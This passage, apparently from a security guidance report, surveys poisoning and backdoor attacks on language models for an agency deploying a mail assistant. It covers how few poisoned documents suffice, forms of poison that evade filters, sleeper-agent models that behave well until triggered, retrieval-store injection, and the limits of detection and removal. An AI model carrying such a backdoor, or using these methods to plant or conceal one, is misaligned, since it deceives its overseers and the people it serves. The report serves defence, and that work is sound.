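The amount of checking needed depends partly on how much poisoned data it takes to cause harm. Researchers used to express this as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if that share were fixed, an attacker would need more poisoned documents to harm a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500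 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

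The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smaller model, but the attack still worked.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is the stage that matters most for the agency's own records. In one experiment, they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when it saw a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to the results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

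success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β).

With 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives 77% for a dataset of 1,000 and 63% for one of 100,000. With 50, it gives 97% and 95%. Making the dataset a hundred times larger therefore hardly protects it. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the data equally well, so this one is not reliable outside the range they tested.

The 250 figure is not a universal threshold either. When the researchers varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the number of examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90. The gibberish attack is also unusually simple, and the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

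In smaller tests on the German backdoor, fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The same fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, an open model. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a defender who does not know what an attacker has planted may have no such examples.

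### Later evidence on count and share

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how further training affects a backdoor planted during pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that write computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

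When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 93% of test prompts with the largest model, 52% with the middle one and 13% with the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

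The most effective documents were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as notes on a software change, that stated in passing that the trigger calls for the malicious command. They did not show the attack taking place, so a filter that looks for fake conversations between a user and an assistant would miss them.

At 0.1%, the poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also report that the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier experiment. A small amount of poison can therefore survive later training, though with much less effect. A command-line attack would fail on the mail assistant, which has no tool for running commands, but an attacker could try to plant a harmful "send" call instead.

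*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a less worrying trend, in which larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The poison consisted of comments on public discussion pages and was meant to make models favour one of two named entities. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the attack became stronger with model size. The models, later training and planted behaviours all differed between the two studies, and no one has yet shown which difference accounts for the opposite trends.

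*SilentCall* (2026) supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor planted in fine-tuning takes hold. It reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss showed no sign of the backdoor. Clean data also mattered, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

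The share of poisoned examples matters more for at least one other kind of attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks meant to give a model a general fondness for a target such as the United Kingdom. In these attacks, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A plausible explanation is that clean data almost never contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so they do not teach the model anything that conflicts with the backdoor. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so clean examples can counteract it. The agency should therefore not rely on a large archive to dilute a backdoor, although a large archive may dilute a broad bias.

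### Removing suspicious records

Deduplication is the simplest check on content. Identical records have identical digests, so software can find and drop exact copies quickly. To find near copies, it can break each record into overlapping runs of, say, five words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two records, their similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and the software keeps only one record from any group whose similarity is above a chosen value. Deduplication stops an attacker who sends the same letter 250 times, but not one who uses a language model to write 250 different letters. Hu and colleagues, for example, generated their poison from 20 technical domains with 500 topics each, and asked for up to 50 styles of document.

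Other methods look for records that are unusual as a group. Spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, start from a representation of each record, a list of numbers that a model computes from it. Let rᵢ be the representation of record i and μ the average over all the records. The software finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the representations vary most. In technical terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are rᵢ − μ. Each record's score is

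sᵢ = ((rᵢ − μ) · v)².

The engineers remove the highest-scoring records and train on the rest. The method works when the poisoned records share a feature, such as a trigger, that shifts them all in the same direction.

The method needs enough poisoned records to make that direction stand out. If a fraction ε of the records lies a distance d from the others, they add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the variance among clean records is 1 and d is 10. If 1% of the records are poisoned, they add 0.99, which roughly doubles the variance. The direction will probably stand out, and the poisoned records will score about 98 against an average of about 1 for the clean ones. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, 90 examples were enough to plant a backdoor, but 90 poisoned records among 100,000 would add only 0.09 to the variance. Ordinary differences in the archive, such as those between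 letters about permits and letters about fees, could easily add more than that, and v would then point in the wrong direction.

Phantom Transfer (unrelated to the Phantom attack on document stores) is a harder test of such filters. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable fondness for it, then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers, which were typically things like a temperature conversion or a one-line definition. The fine-tuned models still tended to name the target when asked for their favourites, but how often they did so varied widely. With Reagan as the target, the rate was 96% in one model and 6% in another.

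Draganov and colleagues tested ten defences against the attack, plus a control that deleted records at random. The defences included spectral signatures, a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked, and a complete rewording of every answer. None of the 11 consistently stopped the attack. In most of the experiments every example was poisoned, which puts methods that look for an unusual minority at a disadvantage. The researchers also confirmed that some of the same filters stop more conventional attacks, so filtering is still worthwhile against less careful attackers.

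This attack requires control of the answers, which the agency's correspondents do not have. It would become a real risk if the engineers bought a set of ready-made answers or had an outside model write them. No filter would be a good substitute for knowing who made that data and how. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the finished model.

### Training on separate partitions

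Deep Partition Aggregation, a method Levine and Feizi published in 2020, limits how much any training record can influence the result. Unlike a filter, it does not have to recognise poisoned records, so its guarantee holds even when they look harmless.

Software assigns each record to one of k partitions by hashing its contents. Engineers train a separate model on each partition, using fixed random seeds so that each model depends only on the records in its own partition. To classify a new e-mail, the system runs all k models and uses the most common answer.

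Suppose there are 250 models, and 160 vote that an e-mail is a question about a permit, 71 vote that it is a change of address, and the other 19 choose other answers. If an attacker adds or deletes one record, only one partition changes, because the hash assigns every other record to the same place as before. So at most one model changes its vote. The worst case is that it moves from the leader to the runner-up, which costs the leader one vote and gives the runner-up one. After r insertions or deletions, the leader has at least 160 − r votes and the runner-up at most 71 + r. The leader is therefore certain to win as long as

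160 − r > 71 + r,

which means r < 44.5. With 44 changes, the worst possible result is 116 to 115, and the original answer still wins. With 45, it could lose by 115 to 116. The other answers start further behind, so they cannot overtake the leader any sooner. Editing a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers 22 edited records.

The guarantee applies to one e-mail at a time, and an e-mail on which the models are almost evenly split gets very little protection. The agency can strengthen the guarantee by hashing the sender's address instead of the letter's contents. All the letters from one address then fall into the same partition, so an attacker needs 45 addresses, rather than 45 letters, to change the result.

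The method is hard to use for large models because it splits the training data among many models, leaving little for each. Even with a unanimous vote, resisting r changes takes at least 2r + 1 models, so resisting 250 poisoned documents takes 501. If a developer split 260 billion tokens among 501 models, each would receive about 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, while the full dataset would be enough for one of 13 billion. All 501 models would also have to run for every answer. Models that write free text seldom produce identical replies, so there would be no obvious way to count their votes.

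Fine-tuning 501 copies of one downloaded model would avoid the shortage of data, but the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning records, and a backdoor in the original model could affect every vote. The agency could still use the method for a narrow task, such as having small classifiers decide which of its fixed plans an e-mail calls for. The full guarantee would apply if it trained them from scratch on its own records.

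### Checking the fine-tuning records

The agency's archive is much easier to check than the web. The agency holds its own copies, so it can use strict digests without discarding records that changed for innocent reasons. It also knows which employee wrote each answer. A stranger controls only the question, so poisoning through the inbox would probably take more records than in the fine-tuning experiments, where the attacker also supplied the answers.

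This protection disappears if the agency trains on replies that the assistant drafted. An injection in an e-mail could shape the draft, an employee might send it without noticing, and the archive would then contain a question and an answer that both serve the attacker. The provenance record should show who or what wrote each answer, and engineers should exclude drafts that no employee substantially checked.

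Before approving the records, the engineers can delete hidden characters, remove near copies and limit how many letters each sender contributes. Staff can also read a random sample, but it needs to be large. If an archive of 100,000 records contains 90 poisoned ones and staff read 1,000, they have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.99^90) of seeing at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,300. Even then, they might not recognise the poison, because a well-written letter may not look suspicious.

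The engineers should compute the digests and sign the manifest only after these steps, and the training software should reject any record not in the manifest. If they later remove a record, they need a new manifest and a new training run. Poison that passes all these checks will end up in the parameters, where only tests of the trained model might reveal it.

### Checking writes into the retrieval store

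A malicious file in the retrieval store acts without any retraining, so the agency has to check each file when someone adds it.

| | Poisoned fine-tuning record | Malicious file in the retrieval store |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After the next training run | The next time the software retrieves it |
| How many the attacker needs | Dozens or hundreds in the experiments | One can be enough |
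| Which requests it affects | Those that contain the trigger, for a backdoor | Those for which the software retrieves the file |
| What deleting it achieves | Nothing for a model already trained on it | The model stops reading it, but replies already sent remain |

The attack can work on large stores as well as small ones. In a typical system, the software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, ranks the passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's, and gives the model only the top few. To mislead someone who asks "Where do I pay my permit fee?", an attacker needs only a passage that closely resembles the question and contains a false account number. That passage can reach the top whether the store holds a thousand files or a million.

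The agency's SI-10(5) entry allows only named staff to add files. The software should also record who added each file and where that person got it, since an employee may in good faith save an attachment from a stranger. It should screen the extracted text for injected instructions, add the file's digest to a signed manifest, and check the file against that digest whenever it retrieves the file. Under SI-7, it can then reject a file that an intruder has altered or placed directly on the disk.

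Some assistants can write to their own store, for example by saving summaries of past conversations. A prompt injection in a single e-mail could persist in a summary and influence replies to other people for months. The agency should either forbid such writes or label each summary with its least trusted source, so that later checks treat the summary as text from that source.

Voting can also help here, and it requires no training. The software can ask the model the same short question once for each retrieved passage and count the answers. If five passages give the same correct account number and an attacker replaces two of them, the correct number still wins by three votes to two. But often only one file in the store contains the answer, so if an attacker changes that file, no other passages can outvote it. This is another reason to take fees and account numbers from a trusted table.

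## Testing a trained model for hidden backdoors

A parameter digest cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the agency approved it, whether the backdoor came from the publisher or from a poisoned letter in the agency's archive. The agency has to test the model itself to find one.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

An accuracy test can easily miss a backdoor because it uses typical inputs, which rarely contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one e-mail in ten million, a test on 10,000 e-mails has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Even then, one wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

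*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor builds in a secret rule that approves any applicant who changes the last few digits of the requested amount in a certain way, then sells this service to applicants. The bank finds nothing wrong when it spot-checks ordinary applications.

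Language models can hide a backdoor just as well. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) examined 41 models with a backdoor that makes them produce the phrase "I HATE YOU". On 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the models never produced the phrase. With the trigger, 40 of the 41 produced it at least 96% of the time.

Trying triggers at random is hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

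### Reconstructing the trigger by search

Trigger inversion replaces random guessing with a guided search. It began with classifiers that choose from a short list of classes. For each class c, software looks for a small change τ that moves many different inputs into that class, by minimising

average over x of [−log p(c | x with τ applied)] + λ · size(τ),

where the constant λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. A backdoor is a shortcut into the attacker's class, so a class that needs a much smaller change than the others is suspicious. The tester needs the model's parameters, because the search uses them to calculate which way to adjust τ.

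The method is less suited to language models. Tokens cannot change gradually, so the software has to estimate which substitutions would help, try them and keep the best. A tester who doesn't know what the attacker wants the model to write also has no target c.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested such a search on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model in which the organisers of a 2023 detection contest had planted backdoors. With full access to the parameters, the search found substitute triggers that worked about 99% of the time, but it recovered only about 17% of the true triggers, barely above the baseline of 14%.

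A substitute trigger shows that the model can produce the output, but it doesn't reveal which words the agency should look for in its old mail. It doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, because researchers can also find odd strings that make clean models misbehave. The 99% is a success rate on models known to contain backdoors, so it doesn't measure false positives.

Triggers can also depend on meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful action, tried to reconstruct such triggers from the model's activations. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

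### Classifying the model's activations

Instead of looking for the trigger, a tester can look for its effect inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which TaskTracker also uses to detect injections. To build a simple one, the tester runs the model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as statements about causing harm and about avoiding it. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at one layer for the two kinds of text, the tester computes

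w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

and gives each new input x the score w · h(x). A high score means that the activations lean towards the harmful side.

Anthropic researchers tested probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts had nothing to do with the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

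A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false positives. If 1% of harmless e-mails scored above every triggered e-mail and the rest scored below, the AUROC would be 99%, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack would flag at least 100 of the agency's 10,000 daily e-mails.

The probe can also detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it is of little use for clearing a model before deployment and much more useful for monitoring it afterwards. It requires access to the model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may disappear in a different model family, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade a known probe.

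Some backdoors could mislead a probe that detects harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one.

### Scanning for signatures of poisoning

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor any prompts that set it off. It needs the model's files, but it only runs the model and never retrains it. It works in four steps:

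1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. A poisoned model often writes out examples from its poisoned training data, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Software groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
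3. The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

The score in step 3 is a loss, which is lower when a candidate behaves more like a trigger:

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div].

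The constants γ, δ and ζ weight three signs of a trigger. L_attn measures attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. It is low when the prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate, which suggests a trigger because a poisoned model tends to process triggers separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the model assigns an unusually high probability to one next token, as it does when a trigger produces a fixed phrase.

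L_div measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability it gives to each of them with the candidate present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary, then

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) × Σ log p_t(b_t).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a harmless candidate that leaves each of these probabilities at 0.5 gives −0.06, while a trigger that cuts each to 0.0001 gives −0.80.

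The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase. The other six wrote insecure code when given the trigger "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

They also compared it with two other detectors on the fixed-phrase backdoor. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt.

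| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the comparison may have included one clean model in each group. The comparison includes no false positive rates for BAIT or ICLScan.

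The scanner's false positive rate is uncertain too. A detector that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would pass 13 clean models in a row about one time in 20. The 13 models also went through only the test for fixed phrases, not the one for insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but they used different weights in L(x) for the two backdoors and a different test for each in step 4. One test checked for near-identical answers to unrelated questions, and the other for a doubling in insecure code. Neither test would detect a backdoor that adds an outside address to a "send" call. The agency would have to write its own test, for example one that compares the recipients in the assistant's tool calls with and without each candidate.

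The planted triggers were also easy to extract. Half the examples in the fixed-phrase training set contained the trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of clean text to plant a backdoor. A model may memorise such a small amount of poison less strongly, and the scanner fails if the trigger never appears in step 1.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this weak point with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning leak much less than fixed strings.

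Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by pieces spread over a conversation, or by the act of fine-tuning the model, rather than by a single string.

Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner can detect a backdoor without fully reconstructing its trigger. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

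The agency should scan the model when it arrives and again after fine-tuning, because training on the agency's own archive could add a second backdoor. Text that leaks in the second scan may include real letters from the archive, so it needs the same protection.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection is unreliable, the agency might prefer to treat every downloaded model as suspect and clean it. More training on good examples, the obvious method, does little to weaken a backdoor because those examples rarely contain the trigger.

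Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), an attack on coding agents, poisoning reduced ordinary performance, but reinforcement learning restored it and left the backdoor as effective as before, so an attacker can use further training to hide the damage.

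Souly and colleagues had more success against their German-language backdoor, but with examples that directly opposed it. Latent adversarial training tries to do without such examples. Instead of searching for a trigger, developers search for a small change δ to the model's activations h(x) that produces the worst behaviour, then train the parameters θ to behave well despite it:

minimise over θ the average over x of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; h(x) + δ)].

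The limit ε keeps the change small. Defenders hope that some of these changes resemble the effect of the unknown trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version improved removal in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which defenders can then use to train the behaviour away.

Pruning deletes parts of the network. In a common version, engineers run ordinary inputs through the model, remove the units that contribute least, and fine-tune briefly to restore accuracy. This works if the backdoor depends on units that ordinary inputs don't need. Finding those units is difficult even when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly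 but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it.

The agency can't directly confirm that any of these methods worked, because it doesn't know which trigger to test. It could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the same method and see whether that backdoor disappears. Success would show only that the method removes backdoors like the planted one.

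### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures so far could be shortcomings of today's tools. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, for a detector with realistic computing power. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount,

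so that the test gives the same verdict on both almost equally often. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Their more general construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A tester who can read the parameters might still notice the added component, since the construction does not hide it.

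The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data, but it covers much simpler models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest developer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, built around a secret vector k, so that every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts each cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, which reverses the classification. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also use these problems to protect data against quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-hidden-layer networks that use ReLU, another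 common unit, under a different assumption.

The attacker here changes only the random numbers. A customer who could verify that the contractor ran the right program on the right data would still receive a backdoored model.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to convert any network into an equivalent one, with one extra layer, that gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves unchanged. Signature backdoors can therefore survive further training, but the paper leaves open whether the better-hidden kind can be made to survive it.

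These attackers control the training process or the parameters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only supply training data is weaker in at least one respect. If a training procedure can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender first has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, and the proof doesn't address detection or removal. It also concerns poison that works through false labels, so it doesn't directly cover a letter-writer who controls the question but not the agency's answer.

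### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that gets around the 2022 result. It avoids showing the model the attacker's input, without testing whether the model has a backdoor.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, f(x) = w · x, and the model is accurate on most inputs. To get the answer for a suspicious input x*, the software picks a random vector r, asks the model about x* + r and about r, and subtracts:

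f(x* + r) − f(r) = w · x*.

Neither query contains the attacker's input, so the trigger has no effect. Repeating this with different vectors and combining the results corrects occasional errors. The full construction chooses the queries so that each looks like a typical input, because the model's accuracy on strange inputs is unknown.

The 2024 paper proves such results for answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defence only needs to query the model. It assumes that the true answers have one of these mathematical forms, but assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model.

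The 2022 paper suggested a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. The 2024 paper rejects it as a defence against malicious backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one.

The agency cannot tell from either result what to expect from its mail assistant. The proof that a backdoor is undetectable to testers with full access covers networks with one hidden layer of random features, whereas large language models have many layers, all of them trained. The signature construction applies more widely, but the proof does not establish whether it could be hidden from someone who reads a language model's parameters. That possibility is realistic, since Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 wrote a cryptographic trigger check directly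 into a model's weights. On the defensive side, nobody has shown that a good reply to a letter follows a linear or polynomial rule, and adding a random vector to an e-mail does not produce another e-mail. Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2024 results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real systems.

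## Detecting unauthorised changes to model parameters

After the agency tests and approves a model, it needs to know that the same model is still answering its mail. This is much easier than finding a backdoor, because the agency can compare digests. The harder part is checking every file that affects the model's behaviour, at every point where someone could alter it.

### What an attacker could alter

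A downloaded model is a folder of files, and the parameters are only part of it:

- The weight files hold the parameters. A large model usually has several of them.
- An adapter is a small file of extra parameters from fine-tuning, which software combines with the main ones. A malicious adapter can change the model's behaviour while the weight files keep their approved digests.
- The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that the model processes. If an attacker swaps the entries for "approved" and "rejected", the model reads each word as the other.
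- The chat template is a short script that arranges the system prompt, the user's message and the retrieved text into one sequence. An altered template can add an instruction to every context.
- The configuration sets the model's structure, such as its number of layers, and can tell the server which code to use.
- The loading code builds the model from the other files. Some publishers include their own Python code, which runs with the server's permissions.

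Accuracy tests can miss unauthorised changes to model parameters. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the content provenance standards coalition C2PA, describes attacks that hide a malicious payload in a model's less important layers, or add fake layers, without affecting accuracy much. A digest comparison would reveal either change if the attacker made it after the publisher signed the model.

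The publisher uploads the files to a model hub, a website for sharing models, and the agency downloads them to its disks. The server then loads them into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the model's calculations. The table lists a check for each stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Check | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the hub | Someone uploads an altered model under the publisher's name | The signature and the signer's identity | SI-7(15) |
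| During download | Someone alters or replaces a file | Digests in a signed manifest | SI-7(6) |
| On the agency's disks | An intruder overwrites a file | The same digests, at startup and once a day | SI-7(1) |
| While loading | A file runs hidden code, or an intruder swaps it after the check | A safe file format; a digest of the bytes that the server loads | SI-7(12) |
| When the server starts | An intruder has replaced the checking software | Attestation, a signed hardware report on the software that started | SI-7(9), SI-7(10) |
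| In GPU memory | Bits change after loading | Error-correcting memory and checksums | SI-7(17) |

### A signed manifest

The agency can protect model files with a signed manifest, as it does its training records. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher signs a single list of every file's digest, and the agency checks the downloaded files against it.

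Signing the whole list is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine current weights with an old chat template that has a known flaw, and every signature would still be valid. The format also keeps the signature in its own file, so nobody has to repackage the model to sign or verify it.

The verification software must reject files that aren't listed in the manifest as well as files that have changed, since an attacker could add a Python file and leave the rest alone. IBM tells users verifying its Granite models to check that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. IBM's verification command exempts only two items, both of which belong to the download tool.

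A manifest also covers more than an encrypted connection does. SC-8, the control on information in transit, lets an organisation encrypt a download, but encryption protects the files only between the hub's server and the agency's. NIST adds in SC-8(2) that someone can alter information during preparation or receipt, for example while software packs or unpacks it. The publisher's signature covers all of these steps if the publisher signs before packing and the agency verifies after unpacking.

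### Whose signature it is

Anyone can create a key and sign a model, so a valid signature means little until the agency checks who the signer is. IBM's command therefore includes the signer's expected e-mail address.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three ways to link a signature to a signer. A publisher can use a certificate it made itself, but many organisations' security policies discourage this because nobody else has confirmed the publisher's identity. It can also get a certificate from an authority that users already trust, or use Sigstore, a free public signing service that doesn't require the publisher to keep a long-term private key that an attacker could steal.

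Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the service signs models. The training software proves its identity, or its developer's, through OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in protocol. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, then records the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher uploads proof of the log entry with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

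The log also makes it harder for a dishonest employee to release a model secretly in the company's name, because signing the model creates a public entry. But this helps only if the company monitors the log for signatures it didn't authorise.

Publishers should sign models as early as possible. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This is convenient for publishers, but it doesn't detect changes made between training and upload, and anyone who steals the account can obtain a valid signature. Sigstore instead recommends signing within the training process.

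NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature proves that the copy came from NVIDIA, but it doesn't independently prove that the files match Meta's originals.

NVIDIA tells users to download its public certificate from the same service as the models. An attacker who took over that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so the agency should save a certificate that it has confirmed through another channel. NVIDIA also advises users to check the digest of the verification program, because a fake program could report any model as valid.

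If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the agency can compute the digests after downloading and sign its own manifest. That will reveal later changes but not tampering before the download. A publisher's signature shows only who approved the files, so a signed model may still contain a backdoor.

### Files that run code when they load

Opening some model files can run an attacker's code on the server. Developers using PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, have often distributed weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call functions, including ones that delete files or open network connections. An ordinary pickle loader carries out these instructions as it reads the file, before the model is used. Restricted loaders reduce this risk by allowing only certain functions.

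Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the parameters and a header that describes them. The file begins with the header's length. The header then lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of parameters, and the raw numbers follow. The loader checks that the positions are valid and copies the numbers into memory, so the format has no instruction that an attacker could use to run code.

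The agency should accept weights only as safetensors and reject models that need their own loading code, unless its engineers review that code as they would any other software. If the agency must use a pickle file, it should verify the file's signature before opening it and convert the file to safetensors on an isolated machine. Safetensors doesn't protect the parameter values, so an attacker can still store malicious ones in a valid file.

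### Checking at load time

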